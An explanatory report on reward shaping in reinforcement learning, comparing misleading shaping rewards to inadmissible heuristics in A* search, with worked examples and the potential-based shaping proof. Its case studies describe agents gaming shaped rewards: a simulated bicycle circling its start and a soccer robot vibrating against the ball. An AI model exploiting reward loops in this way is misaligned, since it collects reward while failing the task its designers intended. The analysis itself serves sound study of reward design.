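# Deceptive reward functions as inadmissible heuristics: when reward shaping pulls an agent away from the optimal policy

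## Rewards, shaping and heuristics

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task so that a learning program masters it sooner. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, called shaping "powerful but precarious". It is precarious because the agent learns from the extra rewards as well as the task's own, and may end up collecting the extra rewards and neglecting the task.

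Heuristic search, the branch of computer science behind route planners, has a similar problem. A program that uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance can find a route very quickly, but some estimates lead it to a route that is not the shortest. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson et al., 2018) compares a reward function that leads an agent astray to an "inadmissible heuristic". This comparison needs some definitions, and one very small task can illustrate most of them.

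### A corridor of four cells

One example is an agent in a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Moving left from cell 0 leaves it in place. Entering cell 3, the goal, gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

The corridor is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP has states (the four cells), actions (left and right), transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, which the next paragraph explains. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. In the corridor they are all 0 or 1, because each move has only one possible outcome. "Markov" means that how the agent reached a state, such as cell 2, makes no difference to what can happen from there. The 10 at the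 goal is the task reward, the reward that defines what the designer wants done.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The usual score for comparing policies is the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and in the corridor it will be 0.9. From cell 2, moving right earns the reward immediately, so the return is 10. From cell 1, the reward is one step further away, so the return is 9, and from cell 0 it is 8.1. An agent that starts in cell 0 and wastes two steps gets only 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6.

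An optimal policy earns the highest expected return ("expected" because chance plays a part in most tasks). The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the highest expected return obtainable from it. In this example, V*(0) = 8.1, V*(1) = 9 and V*(2) = 10, while V*(3) = 0 because nothing more happens after the goal. Each of the first three values equals the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the value of the state that action leads to. In cell 0, going right gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and bumping into the wall gives 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. An agent that had the optimal values could act optimally by looking one step ahead.

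Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar strip of cells with different values of the discount factor γ. With γ = 0, only the final step into the goal has any value, so an agent further away has no reason to prefer one direction. With γ = 1, every move is worth the same, since the agent can always reach the goal later. A value in between favours the shortest path, which is usually what the designer intended.

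### What a shaping reward is for

All this is easy with a map of the corridor, but a learning agent normally has no map and has to find the reward by trying things. Murphy calls this difficulty sparse reward. Almost every action gives zero reward, so the agent gets feedback only when it happens to reach the goal. An agent that moves at random needs 12 steps on average to get from cell 0 to cell 3, though the shortest route takes only 3. For a goal n cells away the average is n(n + 1), which comes to 10,100 for a corridor of 100 steps. In a less forgiving task, where every wrong move sent the agent back to the start, reaching a goal only 20 steps away would take about two million random moves on average.

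Finding the goal once is also not enough. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, so knowledge of the reward spreads backwards one cell at a time. Suppose that all estimates start at zero and each new figure replaces the old one. The first arrival at the goal then changes only the estimate for "right in cell 2", which becomes 10. "Right in cell 1" becomes 9 only when the agent next makes that move, and "right in cell 0" can become 8.1 only after that.

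The designer knows that the goal is on the right and can convey this to the agent by adding a shaping reward F to the task reward. If F is 1 for every move to the right, for example, the agent gets feedback from its first correct move. The designer hopes to get the same final behaviour with much less wandering.

Whether that happens depends on the learner and on the size of the bonus, b. An agent in cell 2 can enter the goal for a return of 10 + b. It can also step back to cell 1 for no reward, step right again for another b, and repeat this forever, for a return of b × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 4.74b. With b = 1, the returns are 11 and 4.74, so "always go right" is still optimal. With b = 3, they are 13 and 14.2, so the best policy under the new rewards is to move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 indefinitely, which earns nothing on the original task. The optimal policy changes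 when b is about 2.68.

That failure is a changed optimum: the policy that is best under the shaped reward is not best for the task.

The smaller bonus is safe for an agent with unlimited time to explore, but it can trap a cruder Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest current estimate and breaks ties at random. With b = 1, the agent's first move right out of cell 0 raises the estimate for that move to 1. In cell 1 both actions still have estimates of zero, so it picks one at random. If it goes left, it gets no reward but returns to a cell where its best estimate is 1, so the estimate for "left in cell 1" rises to 0.9 while "right in cell 1" stays at zero. From then on the agent moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1, and its estimates for those two moves settle at about 5.3 and 4.7. Both are accurate for what it is doing, but it never tries going right from cell 1, which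 would have been worth 10.9.

The same trap exists in cell 2, so this learner reaches the goal in only one case out of four. Without the shaping reward, it would always reach the goal eventually, because with every estimate at zero it would move at random until it got there.

This second failure is a misled search, in which the optimal policy is unchanged but a limited learner or planner does not find it. The two failures need different remedies. When b = 1, an agent that occasionally tries a random move will eventually get out of the loop. When b = 3, the same exploration only makes the agent more certain to settle on pacing, because pacing earns the most reward.

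A well-known way to rule out the first failure is to use a form of shaping reward that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified this form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and called the property policy invariance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. Neither result guarantees that a given learner will find an optimal policy in reasonable time.

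### Heuristics, and which way the signs run

A heuristic is an estimate that guides a search. The search looks for the shortest path from a start to a goal on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links of given lengths. For each node n, the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining distance to the goal, and the program uses this estimate to decide which node to examine next. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is a natural choice.

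A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. It is inadmissible if it does so at even one node.

The term "admissible" goes back to A*, the search algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. They proved that A* finds a minimum-cost path whenever the heuristic is a lower bound on the true remaining cost. They called the algorithm admissible, but later writers applied the word to the heuristic.

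Search minimizes cost, while reinforcement learning maximizes value. The two are easy to confuse, so it helps to write the corridor problem both ways. As a search problem, let each step cost 1, so that the remaining cost from cell 0 is 3. Murphy turns a shortest-path problem into an MDP by giving every step a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. With γ = 1, the optimal value of cell 0 is then −3, the negative of the search cost.

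Suppose someone guesses that the goal is 5 steps away when it is closer. Value is the negative of cost, so overestimating the cost as 5 means underestimating the value as −5. This report uses that convention throughout.

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of h is a potential Φ(s), a number the designer assigns to each state to indicate how promising it is. A potential is optimistic if Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) for every state s, and an optimistic potential corresponds to an admissible heuristic.

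| | Search (costs) | Learning (values) |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate | h(n) | Φ(s), here equal to −h |
| True figure for cell 0 | 3 | −3 |
| An optimistic guess | 2, too low | −2, too high |
| A pessimistic guess | 5, too high | −5, too low |
| Condition on the whole estimate | admissible: never above the true cost | optimistic: never below the true value |

### The "inadmissible heuristic"

Anderson and his co-authors designed small video games to defeat game-playing programs. They called a reward function deceptive if its structure leads an agent away from a globally optimal policy. In *Super Mario Bros*, for example, a player who spends all the time collecting coins will probably run out of time before finishing the level. Anderson and his colleagues suggested reading the reward function as a heuristic for the (inverse) distance from a globally optimal policy, which makes a deceptive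 reward function what they called an "inadmissible heuristic".

They make this remark in passing at the end of their motivation, and they do not define a distance between policies or prove anything about one. Still, the remark has some merit. The coins make a poor plan look better than it is, but that alone would be an underestimate of distance, which A* can recover from. The damage occurs when the good plan looks worse than it is and the agent never tries it. In the corridor with the small bonus, the harmful estimate was the value of zero for "right in cell 1", where the true value was 10.9. Undervaluing an action means overestimating its cost, which is what makes a heuristic inadmissible. Even then, harm is not certain, because a search with an inadmissible heuristic may still return the shortest path.

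The comparison with heuristics fails in one respect, because a badly chosen shaping reward can change which policy is optimal. The shaping reward is added to the same sum as the task reward, and the agent maximizes that sum. A*, by contrast, keeps its heuristic separate from the costs it adds up. An inadmissible heuristic can mislead the search by changing the order in which A* examines nodes and when it stops, but it cannot change which path is shortest.

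The games themselves fall on the search side of this distinction. The score is the task, with no shaping reward added, and the player has full access to the rules and the current state of the game. As Anderson and colleagues pointed out, an agent with unlimited computing power could not be deceived under these conditions, because it would work through every sequence of actions and pick the best. Shaping rewards like the one that gives 3 for a step to the right can lead even such an agent away from the optimal policy.

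The word "deceptive" does not imply that the agent lies to anyone. In the games, any intention to trick belongs to the designer, as Anderson and colleagues noted. Shaping rewards usually involve no such intention, since the designer was trying to help and the agent did what the rewards favoured, or seemed to favour given the information it had. So when an added reward makes behaviour worse, the questions are whether it changed the optimal policy and whether the learner found the optimal policy.

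## How an overestimate makes A* search miss the shortest path

A* grew out of work on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that represented its surroundings as a graph and steered by finding short paths through it. According to Pohl (1970), in *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*, the robot could also estimate straight-line distances, and Hart, Nilsson and Raphael worked out how to use those estimates and still obtain a shortest path. Hart and colleagues wrote that the mathematical methods of the time always found the shortest path but often took too long to be practical, while heuristic programs were faster but generally couldn't guarantee finding it.

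### The algorithm on four nodes

For each node n that it has reached, A* keeps two numbers. The first, g(n), is the cost of the cheapest route it has found so far from the start to n. The second is the heuristic h(n), the estimated cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the cost of a whole journey that passes through n. A node is "open" while it is waiting for A* to examine it. The algorithm then runs as follows:

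1. Open the start node.
2. Select the open node with the lowest f. In a tie, prefer the goal.
3. If the selected node is the goal, stop and return the route that led to it.
4. Otherwise "expand" the node: close it, follow every link out of it, and work out g and f for each node at the other end. Open those nodes. If one of them is already closed but the new route to it is cheaper, reopen it. Go back to step 2.

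A graph with four nodes shows how this can go wrong. The start is S and the goal is G. The link from S to A costs 1 and the link from A to G costs 2, so the path through A costs 3. The links from S to B and from B to G cost 2 each, so the path through B costs 4. The true remaining cost is 2 from either A or B, and h(G) is 0.

Suppose first that both estimates are correct, so h(A) = h(B) = 2. Expanding S gives f(A) = 1 + 2 = 3 and f(B) = 2 + 2 = 4. A* expands A and reaches G with g = 3, so f(G) = 3. G now has the lowest f, so A* stops and returns the path of cost 3.

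If h(A) is raised to 4 and h(B) stays at 2, then f(A) = 5 and f(B) = 4, so A* expands B and reaches G with g = 4. The open nodes are now G, with f = 4, and A, with f = 5. A* selects G and returns the path of length 4 without expanding A, which would have uncovered the shorter path.

An underestimate has a much milder effect. Let h(A) = 2 and let h(B) = 0, which is too low for B. Then f(B) = 2 and f(A) = 3, so A* expands B first and reaches G at a cost of 4. A* stops only when it selects the goal for expansion, and A still has a lower f than G, so it expands A next, finds the route of cost 3 and returns it. The underestimate only makes A* expand B unnecessarily.

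The difference is that an underestimate draws the search to a node, where the real link costs correct the error. An overestimate keeps the search away from the node, so the error can survive to the end. (Learning algorithms that explore by assuming the best about untried actions rely on the same asymmetry.)

### Why admissibility is enough

To state the proof by Hart and colleagues, let g*(n) be the cost of the cheapest route from the start to n, h*(n) the true remaining cost from n to the goal, and C* the cost of a shortest path from start to goal. Then g*(n) + h*(n) = C* for every node n on a shortest path.

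The proof first shows that, until A* stops, some open node n′ on a shortest path already has the correct g. On any shortest path, n′ is the start node before the first expansion, with g = 0. After that, n′ is the node that follows the furthest node on the path that A* has closed with the correct g. When A* expanded that furthest node, it also gave n′ the correct g, because the link between them belongs to a shortest path. If n′ were closed, it would itself be the furthest such node, so it must be open.

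Admissibility now gives

f(n′) = g*(n′) + h(n′) ≤ g*(n′) + h*(n′) = C*.

Suppose A* were about to stop with a path that costs more than C*. Because h is 0 at the goal, the goal's f would equal that path's cost and so exceed C*. But n′ is open with an f of at most C*, so A* would select n′ instead.

The search could still run forever. Hart and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that every link costs at least some fixed positive amount δ. Any node more than C*/δ links from the start then has an f above C*, and A* never expands it because it always chooses n′ first. That leaves a finite number of nodes, and A* can reopen each of them only a finite number of times.

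In the failed search above, A is the node n′. It is open, it lies on the shortest path, and its g value of 1 is correct. But the inequality fails, because f(A) is 5 and C* is 3.

The same argument shows roughly how large an overestimate must be to matter. If h is never more than e too high, f(n′) is at most C* + e, so A* cannot return a path that costs more than that. The two paths in the example differ by 1, so an overestimate of less than 1 is harmless. When h(A) is exactly 3, A and B tie, and the result depends on which the program expands first.

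### Overestimates that do no harm

The proof uses the value of h only at nodes on one shortest path, so h can be arbitrarily high at other nodes without making A* return a longer path. Let h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 5. This heuristic is inadmissible because the true remaining cost from B is 2. A* computes f(A) = 3 and f(B) = 7, expands A, reaches G at a cost of 3 and stops. It never expands B, but the path through B costs 4, so the result is still optimal.

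Karpas and Domshlak (2012), in *Optimal Search with Inadmissible Heuristics*, called a heuristic h globally admissible if every solvable problem has at least one optimal solution along which h never overestimates. They credited the underlying observation to Dechter and Pearl (1985) but found no earlier formal definition of the property. Planning programs already relied on it. For example, they sometimes discarded one of two symmetric branches of a search, which amounts to giving that branch an estimate of infinity.

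Karpas and Domshlak's own method relies on the fact that every action in an optimal plan must have some use. In one of their examples, two trucks and a package are at one place and the package has to go to another. Once the package is on the first truck, it can still be unloaded and moved to the second, but no optimal plan does this. A heuristic can therefore overestimate the cost of such detours, and A* will still find an optimal plan. They tested the idea on problems from international planning competitions, with A* modified to recompute a state's estimate whenever it finds a lower-cost route to that state. Their heuristic solved 547 problems, against 531 for the admissible heuristic it was built on, and expanded about 21% fewer states on the problems that all versions solved. A more aggressive version, which protected only one optimal plan from overestimates, solved 514. They attributed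 this to the loss of the other optimal plans, which made the search take longer to find a solution.

A* can find the shortest path even if its heuristic is not admissible at every node. With h(A) = 4 and h(B) = 5, the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost at A, which is on the only shortest path. But f(A) = 5 is still below f(B) = 7, so A* returns the path of cost 3.

| h(A) | h(B) | Admissible? | Order of selection | Cost of path returned |
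|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | S, A, G | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | yes | S, B, A, G | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | no | S, B, G | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | no | S, A, G | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | no | S, A, G | 3 |

Ignoring ties, A* misses the shortest path in this graph only if h(A) is greater than 3 and exceeds h(B) by more than 1. Whether an inadmissible heuristic makes A* miss the shortest path depends on which nodes have errors and the relative sizes of those errors.

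### Consistency

Consistency is a stronger condition than admissibility. A heuristic h is consistent if h is 0 at the goal and h(u) ≤ c(u,v) + h(v) for every link from u to v, where c(u,v) is the cost of the link. If v is one kilometre down the road from u, the estimate may fall by at most one kilometre from u to v. Straight-line distance is consistent because of the triangle inequality.

Every consistent heuristic is admissible. Along a shortest path from any node n to the goal, the estimate falls by at most the length of each link and ends at 0, so at n it cannot exceed the path's total length, which is h*(n).

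Estimates can be inconsistent with each other even when none of them is too high. Hart and colleagues gave an example in which the estimate at the start is 8, while a node 6 units away has an estimate of 1. Neither figure is too high, but by the first estimate no path to the goal is shorter than 8, while by the second a path through that node could be as short as 7. The second estimate was therefore calculated without some information used in the first.

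Step 4 includes the reopening rule because a heuristic can be inconsistent. A graph in the University of Washington's *CSE 473 Informed Search* (2023), a set of course notes, shows what happens without the rule. Two routes lead from S to a node C, one through A at a cost of 1 + 1 and one through B at a cost of 1 + 2. Getting from C to the goal costs 3, so the path through A costs 5 in total and the path through B costs 6. Suppose h(A) = 4, h(B) = 1 and h(C) = 1, all admissible. A* goes through B first and expands C with g = 3. It then expands A, because f(A) = 5 is lower than the 6 now recorded for the goal, and finds that C is reachable at a cost of 2. If A* cannot reopen C, it returns the path of cost 6.

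With a consistent heuristic this cannot happen. Moving along a link raises g by c(u,v) and lowers h by at most that much, so f never falls along a path. Hart and colleagues showed that A* then closes a node only after finding the shortest path to it, so it never needs to reopen one. They also proved that, apart from ties, no other algorithm with the same information and guarantee expands fewer nodes.

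### Weighted A*: a limited loss in exchange for speed

Karpas and Domshlak cited results showing that A* may have to examine an exponential number of states even when an admissible heuristic is almost perfect. Hart and colleagues had already suggested deliberately giving up the guarantee of a shortest path. If the goal lies x units east and y units north, the straight-line distance √(x² + y²) is a lower bound on the distance by road. The sum x + y is easier to compute and usually closer to the road distance, but it is sometimes too high. Hart and colleagues expected that A* would usually still find a shortest path using this sum, often with fewer expansions.

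Pohl made this trade-off adjustable with the evaluation function f = (1 − ω)g + ωh, where ω is between 0 and 1. At ω = 0 the search ignores the heuristic h, at ω = 0.5 it behaves like A*, and at ω = 1 it ignores the cost so far, g. The usual form today is f = g + w × h, with a weight w of at least 1, which orders the nodes the same way when w = ω/(1 − ω). Pohl noted that the search still finds a shortest path as long as the inflated estimate stays below the true cost. He warned that larger weights can lead to long and circuitous paths.

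There is a limit to how much worse they can get, provided that the original h is admissible. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, credited the algorithm to Pohl and the limit to later work, including Pearl's 1984 book. The proof uses the same open node n′ as before:

f(n′) = g*(n′) + w × h(n′) ≤ g*(n′) + w × h*(n′) ≤ w × (g*(n′) + h*(n′)) = w × C*.

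When A* selects the goal, the goal's f is the cost of the returned path and is no higher than f(n′), so that cost is at most w times the optimum.

The misleading heuristic from the four-node graph is an admissible heuristic multiplied by 2. The original has h(A) = 2, which is exact, and h(B) = 1, which is too low, and A* finds the path of cost 3 with it. Doubling it gives h(A) = 4 and h(B) = 2, the values that led A* to the path of cost 4, within the bound of 6. A* chose the longer path because doubling enlarged an error that already favoured B. If both original estimates had been exact, A* would have found the shortest path with any weight w, because f(A) = 1 + 2w is always less than f(B) = 2 + 2w.

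The last inequality in the proof is loose because it multiplies g*(n′) by w only to simplify the formula. Without that step, the bound in the example drops from 6 to 5. To measure the slack in practice, Holte and colleagues ran weighted A* on 568 planning problems from 42 domains, using six heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the heuristics, the median solution was optimal at every weight, and for the sixth, the median was at most 10% above the optimum. These results may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the sample contained only problems with a known optimal cost that every combination of weight and heuristic could solve within 30 minutes. In sliding-tile and pancake puzzles and a vehicle-routing task, at least three quarters of the solutions were suboptimal once the weight reached 2, although the worst cases were less extreme than in the planning problems.

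The proof requires only that the inflated estimate never exceed w × h*(n), so the estimate need not be a multiple of an admissible one. *Fast and Loose in Bounded Suboptimal Heuristic Search* uses this to guide the search with an inadmissible heuristic whose values are capped. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) applies the weighting to an algorithm that searches from the start and the goal at once.

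### Moving the heuristic into the link costs

A program can also build the estimates into the link costs and then search by cost alone, which makes it easier to see what an overestimate can and cannot change. Give each link from u to v the new cost

c′(u,v) = c(u,v) + h(v) − h(u).

A link counts as shorter if it leads to a lower estimate and longer if it leads to a higher one. With h(S) = 3 and the misleading values h(A) = 4 and h(B) = 2, the four links change as follows.

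| Link | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 |
| A to G | 2 | 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 |
| S to B | 2 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 |
| B to G | 2 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 |

The path through A now costs 0 and the path through B costs 1. Before the change they cost 3 and 4, so the order and the gap are the same. This is true for any graph and any h. Along a path, each intermediate node adds its estimate on one link and subtracts it on the next, which leaves only h(G) − h(S). Every path from S to G changes by that same amount, here −3. (Potential-based shaping makes the corresponding change to rewards, with Φ = −h.)

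Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with h = 0, can still miss the shortest path under the new costs. It always expands the open node with the lowest cost so far, which for a node n is now g(n) + h(n) − h(S), or f(n) minus a constant. It therefore expands the nodes in the same order as A* did under the old costs and makes the same mistake. It reaches A at a cost of 2 and B at a cost of 1, expands B, reaches G at a cost of 1 and stops. Stopping there is safe only if a route that already costs 2 cannot end up costing less than 1, but the link of −2 from A to G brings the cost of the route through A down to 0.

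Consistency means that no link has a negative new cost, so the cost so far never goes down. If h is only admissible, some links may have negative new costs, but the cheapest way to finish from any node n costs h*(n) − h(n), which is at least 0. So once the goal has the lowest cost so far, no other open node can lead to a cheaper finish. The overestimate at A makes h*(A) − h(A) equal to −2.

An overestimate can make A* stop before it finds the shortest path, but a program that kept expanding nodes until none were open would still find it.

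### Greedy search, where admissibility gives no protection

Greedy best-first search ignores g and always expands the open node with the lowest h. It is often very fast, but its solutions can be arbitrarily bad, according to lecture slides from the University of Basel. On the four-node graph with the admissible values h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 1, it expands B, reaches G and returns the path of cost 4.

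Admissibility cannot help greedy search find the shortest path, because greedy search uses only the order of the estimates. As the Basel slides note, multiplying h by a constant does not affect the search's behaviour. On a finite graph with positive link lengths, dividing a heuristic by a large enough number makes it admissible, as long as its values are finite and it is 0 at the goal. Greedy search would then expand the same nodes and return the same path as before.

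Suppose the start of a maze is 6 steps due west of the goal, and h is the straight-line distance, which is admissible. A corridor runs east from the start for 5 steps and stops at a wall, with the goal just behind it. The only other route begins with a step west, where h is 7, then goes over the top of the corridor and reaches the goal in 10 steps in total. Greedy search expands the whole corridor first, because the estimates there fall from 5 to 1. If the corridor is a dead end, the search then returns to the open node in the west and finds the 10-step path, after some wasted work.

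A side passage added at the end of the corridor could wind for 39 steps before reaching the goal while staying within 6 steps of it in a straight line. Every estimate in the passage would be below 7, so greedy search would never go back to the western route. It would return a 44-step path even though no estimate was too high.

A* also enters the corridor, because each cell in it has f = 6, while the first step west has f = 8. But in the side passage g keeps growing, however close the goal appears. A* never expands a node whose f is above 10, the length of the shortest path, so it stops exploring the passage within 5 steps and takes the western route.

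## The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of a shaping reward that went wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. They wrote that the second task is harder than it looks because the agent has to keep its balance and find its way at the same time. They used Sarsa(λ), a learning algorithm related to Q-learning that passes each reward back to several recent actions.

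Shaping came from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for getting closer and closer to the desired behaviour. Other researchers had already tried it on robots. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) mention a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard and a group of mobile robots that learned to forage.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a bonus for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading away from it. The agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A later talk on the theorem of Ng and colleagues quotes their remark that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

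A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres gets about 100 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap, then moves the same distance away during the other half. If the agent earns a bonus proportional to the distance gained and no penalty for the distance lost, it gets credit for about 100 metres of progress on every lap, even though it ends each lap where it began.

Some later papers misreport where the bicycle circled. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), for example, wrote in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the bicycle earned its reward by moving near the goal without reaching it. The mistake is understandable, because an agent that maximized the bonus would circle there. Riding straight at the goal earns the bonus all the time, while circling earns it only half the time, so such an agent would ride straight until it was close to the goal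 and only then start to circle (or finish, if the goal were worth more).

Circling the starting point was probably not the best policy even under the shaped reward. The bonus seems to have misled the search, so that the agent found a loop that earned reward before it learned to hold a straight course. The bonus may also have changed the optimal policy, depending on the size of the goal reward and the discount factor. About twenty years later, Le and Chung showed that newer learning algorithms could train a single agent, without shaping, to steer a simulated bicycle to its target without falling.

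Ng and colleagues discussed a similar case in robot soccer, which Forbes and colleagues also recount. The designers rewarded a robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it over and over. Touching the ball is useful mainly because it can lead to a goal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot touches the ball at every second step. The discounted total is then worth about 50 immediate touches, so the robot would prefer a shot that ended the run only if the shot were worth more than that.

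### When a loop earns more than the goal

The bicycle's circle and the robot's vibration are positive reward cycles, loops of states that an agent can repeat to collect added reward without finishing the task. The talk on Ng and colleagues gives a simple example without discounting. Four states stand in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last state into the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for every step to the right along the row. A step right now gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so each round trip earns 1. Going directly from the far end to the goal earns 106, but an agent that paces back and forth earns more than that after 107 round trips.

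With discounting, the value of an endless loop is finite and depends on γ. In the corridor with a bonus of 1, finishing from cell 2 is worth 11 whatever the discount factor, while pacing between cells 1 and 2 forever is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

The loop earns more than finishing when γ/(1 − γ²) exceeds 11, which happens when γ is above about 0.956. The bonus that was safe at γ = 0.9 therefore changes the optimal policy at γ = 0.99, even though the corridor and rewards are the same.

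| γ | Value of finishing from cell 2 | Value of the loop | Largest bonus that keeps finishing optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 4.7 | 2.68 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 49.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 11 | 499.7 | 0.02 |

This is a problem for designers because the tasks that most need shaping also tend to need a high γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to less than 0.003% of its original value, so an agent at the start of a long task would have almost no reason to pursue it. At γ = 0.99, the same reward keeps about 37% of its value, but the loop is more than ten times as valuable as it was at γ = 0.9.

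One response is to reduce the bonus until the agent stops looping. Forbes and colleagues point out that this may also make the bonus less helpful and does not generally guarantee that the original optimal policies stay optimal. In the last row of the table, the bonus has to be below 0.02 for a goal worth 10.

### Charging for the way back

The obvious repair for the bicycle is to charge the agent for driving away from the goal. Potential-based shaping does this systematically. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the added reward

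F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, let the potential Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3, −2, −1 and 0 in cells 0 to 3. With γ = 0.9, the added rewards are as follows.

| Move | Fixed bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 (into the wall) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 to 3 (the goal) | 1 | 1 |

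From cell 2, shaping adds 1 if the agent finishes. A step back adds −0.8 and the step forward again adds 1.1, or 0.99 after discounting, so one round trip adds 0.19. Repeating it forever adds 0.19/(1 − 0.9²) = 1, the same as finishing. Shaping therefore raises the total for finishing from 10 to 11 and the total for looping from 0 to 1. The same holds at γ = 0.99, where one round trip adds 0.0199 and the endless loop again adds exactly 1.

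A single round trip still earns a little, and so does walking into the wall, because all the potentials before the goal are negative and discounting shrinks later ones. Standing at the wall forever adds 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + …, or 3 in total. Walking directly to the goal from cell 0 adds 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81, which is also 3. So a loop can earn positive added reward without giving the agent any reason to prefer it.

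The same method works for the soccer robot. Let Φ be 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it is not. Making contact earns a reward of γ. Breaking contact one step later earns −1, which is discounted to −γ at the time of the first touch, so the vibration earns nothing overall.

### Why potentials leave the optimum alone

Ng and colleagues proved that in every MDP, if the shaping reward F has the potential-based form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a policy is optimal under the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal for the task.

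The proof is easiest to follow along a single run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potentials in the middle cancel in pairs, as the estimates did along a path in A* search. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After N steps, only two terms are left:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as the run continues. The total added reward is then −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. In the corridor, this total is 1 when the agent starts in cell 2 and 3 when it starts in cell 0, matching the sums above.

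Since this is true of every run, it is also true on average when chance plays a part. Every policy's expected return from state s changes by −Φ(s). Let Q*(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under the shaped reward it becomes

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

The shift does not depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the same. The gaps in return between policies also stay the same, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, as Ng and colleagues noted. For example, a policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return in the original task also falls 0.5 short under the shaped reward.

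Their own proof starts from the Bellman equation, the rule that an action's value is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state:

Q*(s,a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′,a′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

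Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))].

The shaped reward is R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Because this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, Q* − Φ is the optimal action value for the shaped task.

The factor γ in the definition of F is easy to overlook, but leaving it out can change the optimal policy. Suppose a designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, and the agent discounts at 0.9. Let cell 2 have a potential of 100 and the other cells 0. From cell 1, the agent gains 100 by moving right and loses 100 by moving back, but the loss comes a step later, so it is discounted to 90. Pacing between the two cells forever is worth about 52.6, while walking to the goal is worth 100 + 0.9 × (10 − 100) = 19. With γ restored, moving right gains 90, a round trip adds nothing, and walking to the goal is worth 9, as in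 the original task.

If γ = 1, the rewards are negative link costs, and Φ = −h, then the shaped reward for a link is −[c(u,v) + h(v) − h(u)], the negative of the reweighted cost from A* search. A potential can therefore be as wrong as an inadmissible heuristic without changing which route is best. Such a potential can still slow learning and waste exploration, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

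### Choosing a potential

An ideal potential would be the optimal value function V*. The optimal value under the shaped reward would then be V*(s) − V*(s), or zero everywhere. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the potentials are 8.1, 9, 10 and 0. Every step towards the goal earns a total reward of 0, including the last, where the task's reward of 10 cancels the potential of the cell the agent leaves. Stepping back from cell 2 earns −1.9, stepping back from cell 1 earns −1.71, and walking into the wall earns −0.81. Each penalty equals the full long-term loss from the mistake, and the agent receives it immediately.

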